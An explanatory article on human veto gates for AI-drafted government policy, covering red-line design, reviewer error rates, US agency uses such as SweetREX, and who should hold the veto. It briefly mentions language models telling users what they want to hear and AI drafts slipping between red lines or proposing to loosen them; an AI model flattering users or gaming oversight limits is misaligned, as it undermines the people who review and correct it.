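# Human veto gates on AI-generated policy proposals

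## What a veto gate is and where AI already drafts policy

A human veto gate is a step in policymaking at which a person can stop an AI-drafted proposal before it takes effect. Every AI-drafted proposal has to pass the gate. "Policy" here means any general rule that an organisation applies to many people or cases, such as a federal regulation, a city ordinance or a company's rules for its suppliers. Veto gates now matter in practice because large language models, the AI systems that write text on request, can produce a plausible draft regulation in minutes, and government departments have started to use them for that.

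The grounds for refusal matter as much as the power to refuse. A *red line* is a limit that people set before they see any proposal, and that no proposal may cross, whatever its benefits. A gate built on red lines lets someone stop a draft for crossing one, but leaves every other judgement about the draft to whoever normally makes policy.

### One proposal, from draft to record

A hypothetical city council uses an AI system to draft policy. One of its red lines is that no policy may cut off a household's drinking water. The finance office asks the AI for a way to collect unpaid water bills, and the AI drafts a rule under which the utility shuts off a home's water once the bill is 90 days overdue.

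The *proposer* of this rule is the AI together with the finance staff who instructed it. The term has to cover both because a model's draft depends heavily on the request. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, notes that language models tend to produce what users want to hear, so it recommends that reviewers see the prompts as well as the output.

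A clerk or a second piece of software then checks the draft against the red lines and flags any clause that might cross one. Only the *veto holder*, the person or body entitled to refuse a proposal, can decide whether to refuse it. In this city, the veto holder is a single reviewer. She reads the shut-off clause, finds that it would leave homes without drinking water, and refuses the proposal. The city then applies its *fallback policy*, the policy that applies after a refusal, which is usually the one already in force. Here that is an older rule under which late payers owe interest but keep their water.

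If she had found no problem, the draft would have gone to the council for the *commit*, the act that gives a proposal effect. A commit can be a vote, a signature or publication. The gate has to come before the commit, because a reviewer who first sees the shut-off rule after the council has voted can object but not block it. The city also needs a *silence rule*, which determines whether a proposal passes or fails when nobody acts on it in time. If silence means approval, the shut-off rule could take effect without review because the reviewer was on holiday.

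The last stage is the record, which should let an outsider reconstruct what the finance office asked for, what the AI wrote, which red line the reviewer applied and why. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, gives a fuller list, taken from a request that his organisation, Governing for Impact, sent to a US agency about one proposed rule. The list covers the AI product, the prompts, the outputs, and how staff used and checked those outputs. Ascher concedes that US law does not obviously require agencies to disclose every such use.

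Over a year the city's AI drafts 400 proposals. Sixteen of them cross a red line and are called *violations*. The reviewer catches 12 and lets through the other 4, which are *missed violations*. She also refuses about 19 of the 384 proposals that cross no red line, and each of these refusals is a *wrongful veto*. All these numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and don't estimate any real reviewer's performance.

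| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses a red line | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Crosses no red line | about 19 | about 365 | 384 |
| Total | about 31 | about 369 | 400 |

The reviewer catches three quarters of the violations and wrongly refuses only about 5% of the acceptable proposals. Most of her refusals (19 out of 31) are still mistakes, because acceptable proposals outnumber violations by 24 to 1. The gate still reduces violations from 4% of what the AI drafts to about 1% of what reaches the council.

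A reviewer could miss the four violations in several ways. She might approve drafts without judging them, which is *rubber-stamping*. She might read them properly but still follow the machine's suggestion when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Or her scrutiny might decline as proposals and false alarms pile up, which is *veto fatigue*. A real city would not know how many violations its reviewer had missed. It would have to find out, for example by submitting a *planted violation*, a proposal that deliberately crosses a red line to test whether the gate catches it.

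### Arrangements that resemble a gate

Advice is the most common of them. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) directs a Regulatory Reform Task Force to evaluate proposed and existing rules and make recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation. The task force may see every draft early and argue against it well, but the Secretary can still go ahead despite its recommendation.

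A power to reverse a decision comes too late to be a gate, even when the reversal is binding. US courts can strike down a federal regulation, and Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* quotes Lauren McFerran, who directs a technology institute at the AFL-CIO union federation, on why AI might make them more willing to do so. Courts look for a supportable connection between the evidence and the agency's decision, which an agency may struggle to show if nobody can tell how its software reached its conclusions. The risk of losing in court may well make agencies more careful, but somebody has to sue first, and people may have lived under the regulation for months by the time a judge rules.

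Unlike a veto, an individual's appeal challenges only how a rule applies in one case. If the shut-off rule were in force, a family could appeal against the loss of its own water and win, but the rule would still apply to everyone else.

A fully automatic filter comes before the commit and can be binding, but no person decides. If the city's software rejected every draft containing the words "shut off", it would pass a rule to "suspend residential service" and reject one forbidding the utility to shut off anyone's water. Such software can help with the flagging stage, but it replaces the gate once its result is final.

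### Red-line veto and open veto

Two gates with the same stages and the same reviewer can give her very different powers. With a *red-line veto*, she may refuse a proposal only for crossing a red line, while an *open veto* lets her refuse it for any reason. Suppose the AI drafts a steep rise in parking fees, which she thinks unfair to shop workers. She can stop it with an open veto, but with a red-line veto she can stop it only if the council has adopted a red line that the fees cross.

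The case for an open veto is that nobody can foresee every bad proposal. If the AI drafts something appalling that no red line covers, a reviewer with only a red-line veto has to let it through and hope the council notices. But an open veto makes the reviewer a policymaker, perhaps an unelected one, with power over parking, zoning and everything else the AI drafts. It also makes her decisions hard to assess. A third party can check a red-line veto against the text of the red line, which is why the 19 wrongful vetoes could be identified as wrongful, whereas an open veto would have permitted all of them.

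### US federal agencies

A US agency usually drafts a regulation, publishes it as a proposed rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule. Significant drafts also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the agency may not publish until OIRA finishes or waives its review. Executive Order 14215 extended this review to the independent regulatory agencies, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how to comply. The review applies whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

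OIRA's review therefore has much of the structure of a gate, since people carry it out before publication. But its grounds are far wider than red lines. OIRA may return a draft for reconsideration because the analysis is inadequate, the rule conflicts with a statute, or the rule is inconsistent with "the President's policies and priorities". That last ground makes the review close to an open veto. The time for review has also shrunk for some drafts. According to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), OIRA now has presumptive deadlines of 14 or 28 days for deregulatory rules, depending on complexity.

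The Department of Transportation has the most explicit plan to have AI write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the department had shown more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini model could draft regulations. The presenter said the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing. His sample document looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the regulatory text itself seemed to be missing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. Staff would correct the drafts, the Secretary could decline to issue a rule on policy or legal grounds, and OIRA could send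 it back. The plan as reported does not give anyone a veto tied to limits set beforehand.

More documents have been released about a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) built to find regulations to delete. DOGE was the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, and its dissolution became public in November 2025. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, citing a Washington Post report, said the tool covered about 200,000 federal regulations, about 100,000 of which were candidates for elimination. DOGE pitched a version called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025, and the reviewer guide and slides were later released through freedom-of-information requests.

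HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The tool goes through the regulations section by section and fills a spreadsheet, with a finding on whether a statute requires each section and a recommendation on what to delete.
2. Policy staff answer each finding with "agree", "disagree" or "exclude".
3. Lawyers upload the spreadsheet, and the tool drafts the rule that makes the deletions. The lawyers edit the draft and send it to OIRA.
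4. After the public has commented, the tool groups the comments into arguments, the lawyers choose which ones to use, and the tool drafts the final rule for them to edit and submit.

One slide puts the working time at 1.2 hours per section, down from 30.

According to the slides, agency staff "make all the decisions", but the instructions make deletion "the default case". An employee who wants to keep a section that the tool would delete should write three or four sentences of justification, while one sentence is enough to delete a section that the tool would keep. Staff who object can discuss it with the people running the exercise, but their objection isn't binding. Public Citizen, an advocacy group opposed to the tool, describes human approval of the tool's drafts as discretionary for the agency.

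SweetREX has nine written criteria, but they are grounds for deleting existing regulations, such as an undue burden on small businesses, and do not limit what the tool may propose. The closest thing to a red line is the question of whether a statute requires the section. A reviewer can overrule a "yes" and recommend deletion, even for a non-legal reason.

It is unclear how much of this happened. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* cites a person familiar with the documents, who said they do not show whether HUD ever wrote or rescinded a rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* says the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft the documents. Much of the other federal activity is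 more modest. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report, describes agencies using AI mainly to manage public comments. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that identifies whether a commenter supports or opposes a rule.

### Other governments

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and amend its laws, through a new cabinet body called the Regulatory Intelligence Office. The rulers of the seven emirates, sitting as the Supreme Council, make the final decision on federal laws and can refuse one for any reason, so this is also an open veto. The announcement is weaker evidence than HUD's instructions to its reviewers, because it shows what the government intends but little about how a draft gets from the AI to the rulers.

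None of these government systems has a full binding red-line veto, which would let a person stop an AI-drafted proposal, before it takes effect, solely because it crosses a limit set in advance. Other governments may have one. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry finds that US administrative law requires human involvement, but that requirement does not create a veto by itself, because an agency can involve people at every stage without giving any of them the power to refuse.

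### Research systems that draft policy from public input

Researchers have mostly worked on the earlier step of getting the public's views into the draft. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave each person an AI agent that interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. Another AI, the Policy Writer, revised a draft as the discussion went on. In the main study, 746 people used this process and two others to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. They preferred having an agent to the baseline, where a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, but most of them liked speaking for themselves best.

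The same team ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. They found that a person gained more influence over the final budget by telling their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative, which is a reason to want some check on the result. In the three processes that Anthis and colleagues describe, however, participants supply views and rate the output but cannot refuse the budget.

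*Creating a Cooperative AI Policymaking Platform through Open-Source Collaboration* (2024) is a plan by the non-profit Humanity Unleashed for an "AI Legislator" that would collect people's values by questionnaire and generate matching policy proposals. Policymakers and the public would then refine the proposals through a shared interface. Refining a proposal is again a form of input, and nobody has a veto in the plan's outline of the system.

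Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, come closer to giving experts a way to object. Their system starts from measures that lay people suggested against harms from AI in the media, 31 of them for political manipulation alone, and searches for good combinations. It scores each combination as

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm as a language model estimates it, C is the cost as experts judge it, D is the support among lay people, and the Greek letters are weights that the user picks. Experts rate cost from 1 to 3, and can also mark a measure "nonviable", meaning legally or technically infeasible. One such mark is enough to set the measure's cost at 4.

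Barnett and colleagues intend the results to support decision-makers, never to replace them, so a cost score suits their purpose. A cost score would not work as a red line, because a high enough M or D in the sum makes up for any C. A city that entered its drinking-water limit as a cost would end up shutting off the water whenever the expected benefits and public support were large enough.

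## Writing red lines that a reviewer can apply

A reviewer with a red-line veto has to decide, yes or no, whether a draft crosses each line. "Protect vulnerable residents" is too vague for her to do that. The people who write the red lines have to turn a value that almost everyone shares into a test that would lead two reviewers to the same result on the same draft.

### From a value to a test

The drafting takes five steps:

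1. Name the harm and the people who suffer it.
2. Choose a feature that the reviewer can observe, either in the proposal's text or in a forecast of its effects.
3. Set a threshold.
4. Say what evidence settles the matter, and who produces it.
5. List the exceptions.

A red line is easier to check when it refers to the proposal's text than when it relies on a forecast. A reviewer can read a clause and see whether it lets a utility shut off someone's water. Red lines based on forecasts cover many more kinds of harm, but whether a proposal crosses one depends heavily on who makes the forecast.

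When drafters choose which feature to measure, they can leave out much of what people care about. Turan, Collins and colleagues have planned software that would ask people which features of a decision they care about and then propose a number for each. For fairness, their example is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. A policy that halved everybody's income would leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. Someone who cares about fairness because they worry about poor people would want a different number, and testing the number on a few imagined policies first can reveal this.

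*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends setting the threshold by marking what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then going through cases to narrow the grey area between them. The post is about limits on the behaviour of AI systems. In its example, a ban on self-replication is easier to define than a ban on "power-seeking" because copying is an identifiable action. In a city, a ban on "shutting off water" is likewise easier to define than a ban on "harming the poor".

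The post also puts the burden of proof on the developer once the line is clear. Applied to policy, this means the proposer has to show that a draft does not cross the line, and the reviewer sends back any draft without a usable forecast.

### Testing "must not harm the poor"

US transit agencies have applied this value for years, because the Federal Transit Administration told them to check whether fare and service changes would fall unfairly on low-income riders. The *Service and Fare Change Equity Policy* (2023) of Boston's transit agency, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), sets a short test. Analysts divide the percentage change in the average fare for low-income riders by the percentage change for all riders. If fares are rising and the ratio exceeds 1.10, the change places a "disproportionate burden" on low-income riders. A plan that raised fares by 10% overall and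 by 12% for low-income riders would have a ratio of 1.2 and fail. The MBTA set the limit slightly above 1 so that errors in the census or its passenger survey would not cause false alarms.

Even "low-income" needs a definition. The MBTA sets the threshold at 80% of the median household income in its area and can adjust the figure every year, while Los Angeles Metro's *Disproportionate Burden Policy* (2019) used a flat $41,500.

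Under a Boston MPO (2025) work plan, evidence about the effects of fare changes comes from the regional planning body, not from the MBTA, which wants the changes. The planning body's staff simulate how the MBTA's proposals would affect different groups, then update the analysis once the MBTA has picked a final set.

The MBTA's test is not a red line, because even after finding a disproportionate burden, the MBTA can adopt the change if it has no practicable way to avoid or soften the effect. A red line allows no such exception, so a city that borrows the method has to be more certain of its threshold.

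Suppose the hypothetical city council starts from "must not harm the poor" and narrows it to what poor households pay the city.

| Step | Boston's fare test | The city's red line |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Fare changes that fall unfairly on low-income riders | City charges that low-income households struggle to pay |
| Feature | Fare change for low-income riders divided by fare change for all riders | Rise in yearly city charges for the average household with an income under $30,000 |
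| Threshold | Above 1.10 for an increase | More than $120 |
| Evidence | Analysis by regional planning staff | The city auditor's central forecast |
| Exceptions | Free-travel days, promotions of under six months and a few others | Emergency charges that end within six months |

A clear case is a waste-collection fee of $25 a month for every household. It adds $300 a year, and the reviewer refuses it.

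A proposal to raise bus fares is harder to judge. The auditor's central forecast is that it will cost the average low-income household $110 a year, with a range from $85 to $140. The proposal passes only because the red line specifies the "central forecast". Without those words, the reviewer could cite the $140 and the transit office could cite the $85, and both would have a reasonable case. The council could have used the top of the range instead, which would have protected low-income households better but also blocked many harmless proposals only because the auditor had poor data on them.

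Then the AI drafts a $400 refundable deposit for anyone who opens a water account. Households get the money back when they move out, so the deposit isn't a charge, and the auditor forecasts no rise in charges. But a family without $400 to spare can't get water. The drinking-water red line doesn't apply either, because it only forbids cutting off an existing supply. The reviewer can veto only proposals that cross a red line, so they have to let this one through and warn the council. The council can vote it down and later change "charges" to "payments" in the red line's wording.

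If the finance office asks the model for more revenue within the red lines, drafts that slip between the lines are a natural result, even if nobody intends them. The MBTA's test also has a gap. It leaves out the size of a fare rise relative to household income, an omission the MBTA attributes to federal requirements. If the MBTA doubled every fare, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the plan would pass, although the increase would take a much bigger share of a poor rider's income.

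### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a limit like the $120 one a rule, because the reviewer knows exactly what to look for. "No proposal may leave low-income households substantially worse off" is a standard, because it specifies a result to avoid and she must judge when a proposal would cause it. She could use it to refuse the deposit, but she could also refuse the bus fares if she thinks $110 is substantial, and nobody could easily show that she was wrong. A list of broad standards can make a red-line veto almost an open one.

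AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered AI systems that automate AI research. In this study, a red line is a limit on AI development that should trigger a large response from developers or governments if it is crossed, so these red lines don't directly concern policy proposals.

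The interviewees split on whether such red lines were a good idea, and even the supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. For example, a score on a named benchmark is easy to check, but a harmless AI system could reach it and a dangerous one could stay under it. Another interviewee called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought that a line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late.

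Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting of progress in automating research. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured transparency measures. Five participants clearly preferred these measures to fixed thresholds. The sample was small and not random, and one author did the interpretive coding alone, so the study is better evidence of which objections experts raise than of how many experts hold them.

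The complaint about concreteness applies fully to policy, and the $400 deposit is an example. The doubts about verification apply only in part. Outsiders can't see what a company trains in private, but a reviewer can read a policy proposal before the commit, so only its forecast effects are open to dispute.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary of a closed meeting of 76 experts in December 2025, records a related objection that any threshold is arbitrary when a danger grows continuously. The $120 threshold is arbitrary too, since a rise of $119 does nearly as much harm. But the council argues about the number only once, before it knows whose proposal will exceed it.

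Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found that vague standards produced more consistent decisions than precise rules in nursing home inspections. Australia had replaced its inspection rules with 31 broad standards, including that a home should be "homelike" and that staff should respect residents' dignity. In a sample of 50 homes, an experienced nurse inspected alongside the government team without conferring, and each side rated every standard on a three-point scale. The reliability coefficient for their total scores was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency. On the homelike standard, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes.

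US inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, most of them much more specific. In one Wisconsin project, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies between them. The two teams agreed on only 8% of these. In Tennessee, a second team repeated a quarter of the first team's citations. In a third study, the two teams visited together and agreement was higher, at 58%.

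These percentages are hard to compare because the American figures count only the failures that somebody cited, while the Australian ones also include every standard that both sides passed. If the Wisconsin teams checked 500 standards in each home, they disagreed on about 400 of 10,000 ratings, which would be 96% agreement by the Australian method. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this by reporting that the Australian raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes, so easy passes do not explain the Australian result. The countries also differed in other ways. For example, 93% of Australian directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards.

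The more useful finding for a veto gate is probably that the American inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. The long list of standards therefore gave them more discretion. Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 44 US inspections and found that nobody could keep hundreds of standards in mind. Inspectors forgot many of them, and one estimated that her state's teams relied on 10% of the state regulations. The Australian teams could go through all 31 of their standards, noting the evidence for and against each one.

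This suggests that the number of lines matters at least as much as their precision. The city could keep its $120 rule and add a narrow standard, "or require any other payment that puts the same strain on a household's budget". The reviewer could then refuse the deposit but would still have no say over parking fees in general.

### Formal limits or direct human judgement

Why should the city write limits at all when a sensible person could judge each proposal? The same question came up about the Open Agency Architecture, researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple's plan for building powerful AI safely. Under it, people write a formal specification of the outcomes an AI must avoid, and software uses a detailed model of the world to check the AI's plans against it. Turan and colleagues want to start with a simpler version for decisions such as how to divide a budget. Their model of the world could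 at first be a panel of experts who write down what they expect each option to do.

The objection is that nobody has such a specification in mind. People would have to judge informally whether the specification was any good, and they are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. If the process depends on informal judgement anyway, they might as well judge the plans directly.

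Davidad replied that informal judgement is unreliable because people disagree with one another, contradict themselves, and judge situations differently when they ought to count as the same. The specification only has to rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. It doesn't have to capture everything people value. He cited law as a precedent, since societies have drawn more and more formal bright lines around things that are definitely bad, and he thought this had greatly reduced them.

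The precedent fits a veto gate better than it fits his own plan. Laws work partly because judges can interpret them in light of their purpose and earlier cases, which a program checking a formal specification cannot do. A city's red line, like a law, is a written limit that a person applies. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that any system able to find a plan that satisfies a specification also puts pressure on the specification's weak points. The city's red lines face the same problem, as the deposit showed.

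The objectors are right that informal judgement is needed at some point. With red lines, the council exercises that judgement when it adopts them. It can spend weeks on a single line and hear from everyone affected, while the reviewer has 400 drafts a year to get through.

### The cost of a long list

Since every red line leaves gaps, the obvious remedy is to add more. Christopher Hunt Robertson's Fifty-Gates Democratic Permissions Threshold takes this far, with a checklist of 50 yes-or-no questions. The checklist is for judging AI systems that would serve as public infrastructure, not for judging policy proposals, but it works like a list of red lines because a single "No" disqualifies the system. Robertson chose pass or fail so that advocates could not argue past the limits one trade-off at a time.

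A reviewer can test some of his gates, such as whether the system refuses all domestic political surveillance. Reviewers would disagree about others, such as whether it can adapt "without becoming irreversible".

Even with 50 good tests, small errors add up. Suppose each test wrongly fails 1% of acceptable proposals, and the errors are independent of one another. The chance that an acceptable proposal passes all 50 is

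0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so the tests together would refuse about 39% of acceptable proposals. In the hypothetical city that is about 152 wrongful vetoes a year out of 384. Five tests of the same quality would refuse about 5%, which comes to the 19 wrongful vetoes that the city has now. To keep to 19 with 50 tests, each test could wrongly fail only about one acceptable proposal in 1,000.

The total depends heavily on the assumption of independence. It would stay at 1% if all 50 tests failed the same few badly written drafts, and it would reach 50% if no two tests failed the same draft. A real list would fall somewhere in between.

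If reviewers behave like the American nursing-home inspectors, they will stop checking many of the lines on a longer list, and the city will get more missed violations along with the wrongful vetoes, even though the list forbids more kinds of harm. The council should therefore add a line only if it can't imagine a benefit large enough to justify the harm. Otherwise, the matter belongs in its ordinary debate.

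### Small proposals that add up

A limit on each proposal does not limit the combined effect of several. If the AI drafts four proposals in a year and each raises the charges on a low-income household by $50, none crosses the $120 line, but together they add $200. Four departments using the same AI tool could produce this result unintentionally, without knowing about one another's proposals.

Boston's policy lets the MBTA avoid an equity analysis of a large service cut by splitting it into smaller ones. A cut to one route counts as major, and so needs the analysis, if it removes at least 25% of the route's weekly hours, but the MBTA adds changes together only when it proposes them at the same time. Two 20% cuts proposed a year apart would each stay under that limit, although together they would remove 36% of the route's weekly hours.

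In Los Angeles, the second cut would trigger the analysis, because Metro's *Major Service Change Policy* (2019) counts a change as major if it reaches 25% "at one time or cumulatively" within 36 months. Sacramento's transit agency, SacRT, has a similar provision in its *Service Change Policy*. For fares, by contrast, the FTA (2012) told agencies to analyse every increase or decrease, however small. This prevents small changes from escaping review, but it doesn't measure their combined effect.

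The city can make its red line cumulative by applying the $120 limit to each proposal together with everything that took effect in the previous 36 months. This requires a running total, which software can keep. The first two $50 proposals bring the total to $100 and pass. The third would bring it to $150, so the reviewer refuses it, even though it is no worse than the other two. That may seem unfair to the department that came third, but it gives departments a reason to agree among themselves which increase matters most. The council also has to decide whether a cut in one charge offsets a rise in another.

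A proposer can still get around a 36-month window by spacing out changes. Three service cuts of 24%, each just over three years after the last, would leave 44% of the original service and never trigger the Los Angeles rule. The alternative is to measure changes from a fixed starting point, such as the charges in 2026 adjusted for inflation. A fixed starting point will eventually block reasonable increases as the city's costs rise, and the council will then have to vote publicly to move it.

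Exceptions need the same care, because a department could otherwise renew a six-month emergency charge indefinitely. Los Angeles lets experimental and emergency changes run for up to a year without an equity analysis. They can continue after that only if the board receives the analysis before the year ends.

Even a good cumulative limit adds up only one kind of harm. If the same family faces a $50 charge and also loses its bus route and its library, a running total of city charges will include only the $50.

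### Who agrees the lines and who may change them

Whoever writes the red lines holds much of the power in a gate. If the reviewer wrote them, she could gradually give herself an open veto by adding more lines, and if the finance office did, it would be setting limits on its own proposals. The council is the natural body to adopt them, after hearing from the public. The FTA similarly required transit agencies' boards to approve the definition of a major service change after public participation. The majority the council needs to adopt a red line is separate from the number of veto holders who must agree to a refusal.

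Rules become less precise when many groups have to agree on them. Governments, the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups all helped negotiate Australia's nursing-home standards, and the wording they could all accept was so broad that critics dismissed it as "motherhood statements".

The lines also have to be open to change. Inflation alone will make a $120 limit tighter every year, and one of the AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected thresholds set today to look "pretty silly" later. The MBTA's board amended its policy six months after adopting it, and the policy provides for public comment on further changes. The council might, however, loosen a line because a proposal it likes is about to cross it. A simple safeguard is to delay each amendment by a few months and apply it only to proposals that arrive after it takes effect.

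An AI can also draft proposals that change the red lines. A proposal to raise the limit from $120 to $500 doesn't itself charge anyone, so it crosses no red line and the reviewer has to pass it. The city can close this loophole by adding a red line against any AI-drafted proposal that changes the red lines or the rules of the gate, so that people have to draft such changes themselves.

Limits can be removed quickly, as happened with the transit rules. The FTA's requirements rested on Department of Transportation civil-rights regulations that covered discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. In June 2026 the department removed the provisions on effects (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations*, Federal Register, 2026). It had a serious legal argument, since the Supreme Court had held that the underlying statute bans only intentional discrimination.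 The department considered keeping a narrower version for some highway and transit cases but decided against it.

But the department issued the change as a final rule without first asking for public comment, using an exception for rules about grants, and the rule took effect the day it was published. Transit agencies no longer have to submit a policy on disproportionate burdens. Boston can presumably keep its low-income fare test, but only as long as its board wants to.

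## Choosing who holds the veto and how many must agree

So far, a single reviewer has held the veto in the hypothetical city. The council could instead keep the veto for itself or give it to a panel of experts, a citizens' assembly (residents chosen by lot to study a question together), or the people a proposal would affect.

| Veto holder | Knowledge | Independence | Time | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
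| One official | Knows the rules well, but nobody corrects her blind spots | Poor if she and the proposer share a boss | Full-time | Clear, because one person signs every decision |
| Expert panel | Strong on forecasts, no special authority on values | Depends on who appoints and pays the members | Part-time | Mainly to whoever appointed it |
| Elected council | Broad but shallow | Poor, since it may have asked for the policy | Little to spare | Voters can remove members |
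| Citizens' assembly | Little at first, better after briefing | Good, because members are chosen by lot | A few weekends a year | Weak, because members go home afterwards |
| Affected people | Best on what a rule does to daily life | Free of the proposer, but with a stake in the result | Little, unless the city pays them | At most to their own group |

The council is the weakest choice for this gate. It already votes on every draft at the commit, so giving it a veto as well adds little. An official or panel that doesn't report to the finance office can apply red lines well, because the council has already settled most of the value judgements.

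### What citizens' assemblies should decide

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits beforehand and that officials act quickly within them.

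A red line is a bound of that kind, so by this argument the city's assembly should help write the red lines and review each year's refusals, while somebody else reads the drafts. Workload is another reason for this division, because an assembly that met on 12 days a year would have to decide 33 drafts a day.

A standing body would have more time. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative citizens who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI systems (documents that set out how a model should behave) from a pool that others had drafted. This is close to a veto holder's job because the council would judge finished texts, but choosing three constitutions is much less work than reviewing 400 proposals.

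In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes asking the public directly what AI should never be allowed to do. AI models would first run a worldwide consultation, which could produce a draft within months. Live online discussions would then test the draft, and citizens' assemblies could later amend or replace it. Landemore concedes that the first stage might be unrepresentative and that the models summarising people's answers are not neutral. She cites an Economist investigation in which 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent to an international survey. If the city uses an AI to summarise what residents want, people should compare the summary with the original answers before any of it becomes a red line.

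The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should study lasting democratic publics instead. This matters for a veto because a council or a tenants' union can still answer for a refusal two years later, after a temporary assembly has dissolved.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of how much power citizens have, from level 0, where an authority decides alone, to level 5, where citizens also control when and how democratic processes are used. At level 1, citizens only advise. At level 2, their decision takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a predetermined process, and at level 3 it is binding. At level 4, predetermined conditions automatically trigger a binding process. An assembly with a veto over every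 AI-drafted proposal would be at level 4 if the law let the council bind itself that far.

The same body can be at different levels for different types of decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4, but its broader policy opinions are only advisory. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for handing over power when a decision has large effects on third parties who can't reasonably opt out. Decisions about drinking water easily meet that test, while decisions about parking fees probably don't. They also warn that binding an authority to a poor process, such as one with badly informed members, can lock in bad decisions.

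### Combining several reviewers

The city also has to decide how many people must agree to refuse a draft. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same problem for organisations that accept or reject projects. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) starts with two people, each of whom approves a project with probability p. If both must approve, the project goes ahead with probability p². If one approval is enough, the probability is p(2 − p). Requiring both approvals stops more bad projects, but also more good ones.

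The city's reviewer approves a violation with probability 0.25 and an acceptable proposal with probability 0.95. Suppose a second reviewer is equally good and their errors are independent. If both must approve, they stop 15 of the 16 violations and wrongly refuse about 37 acceptable proposals. If one approval is enough, they stop only 9 violations and wrongly refuse about one acceptable proposal.

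Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend this to a committee of any size in which a set number must approve. Restated for refusals, if each of n reviewers refuses a draft with probability q, the chance that at least r of them refuse it is

Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from r to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. For three reviewers this gives:

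- any one may refuse: 1 − (1 − q)³
- two must agree: 3q²(1 − q) + q³
- all three must agree: q³

Here q is 0.75 for a violation and 0.05 for an acceptable proposal. The results are averages over many years, so they include fractions of a violation.

| Who must refuse | Violations caught, of 16 | Wrongful vetoes, of 384 | Readings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 12 | about 19 | 400 |
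| Any one of three | 15.75 | about 55 | about 1,116 |
| Two of three | 13.5 | about 3 | about 842 |
| All three | 6.75 | almost none | about 441 |

The last column assumes that reviewers read in turn and stop once the result is certain. When two of three must agree, the third reviewer reads only the drafts on which the first two disagree, about 42. Reading in turn requires fewer reviews but takes longer, and Sah and Stiglitz note that the delay may itself be a disadvantage.

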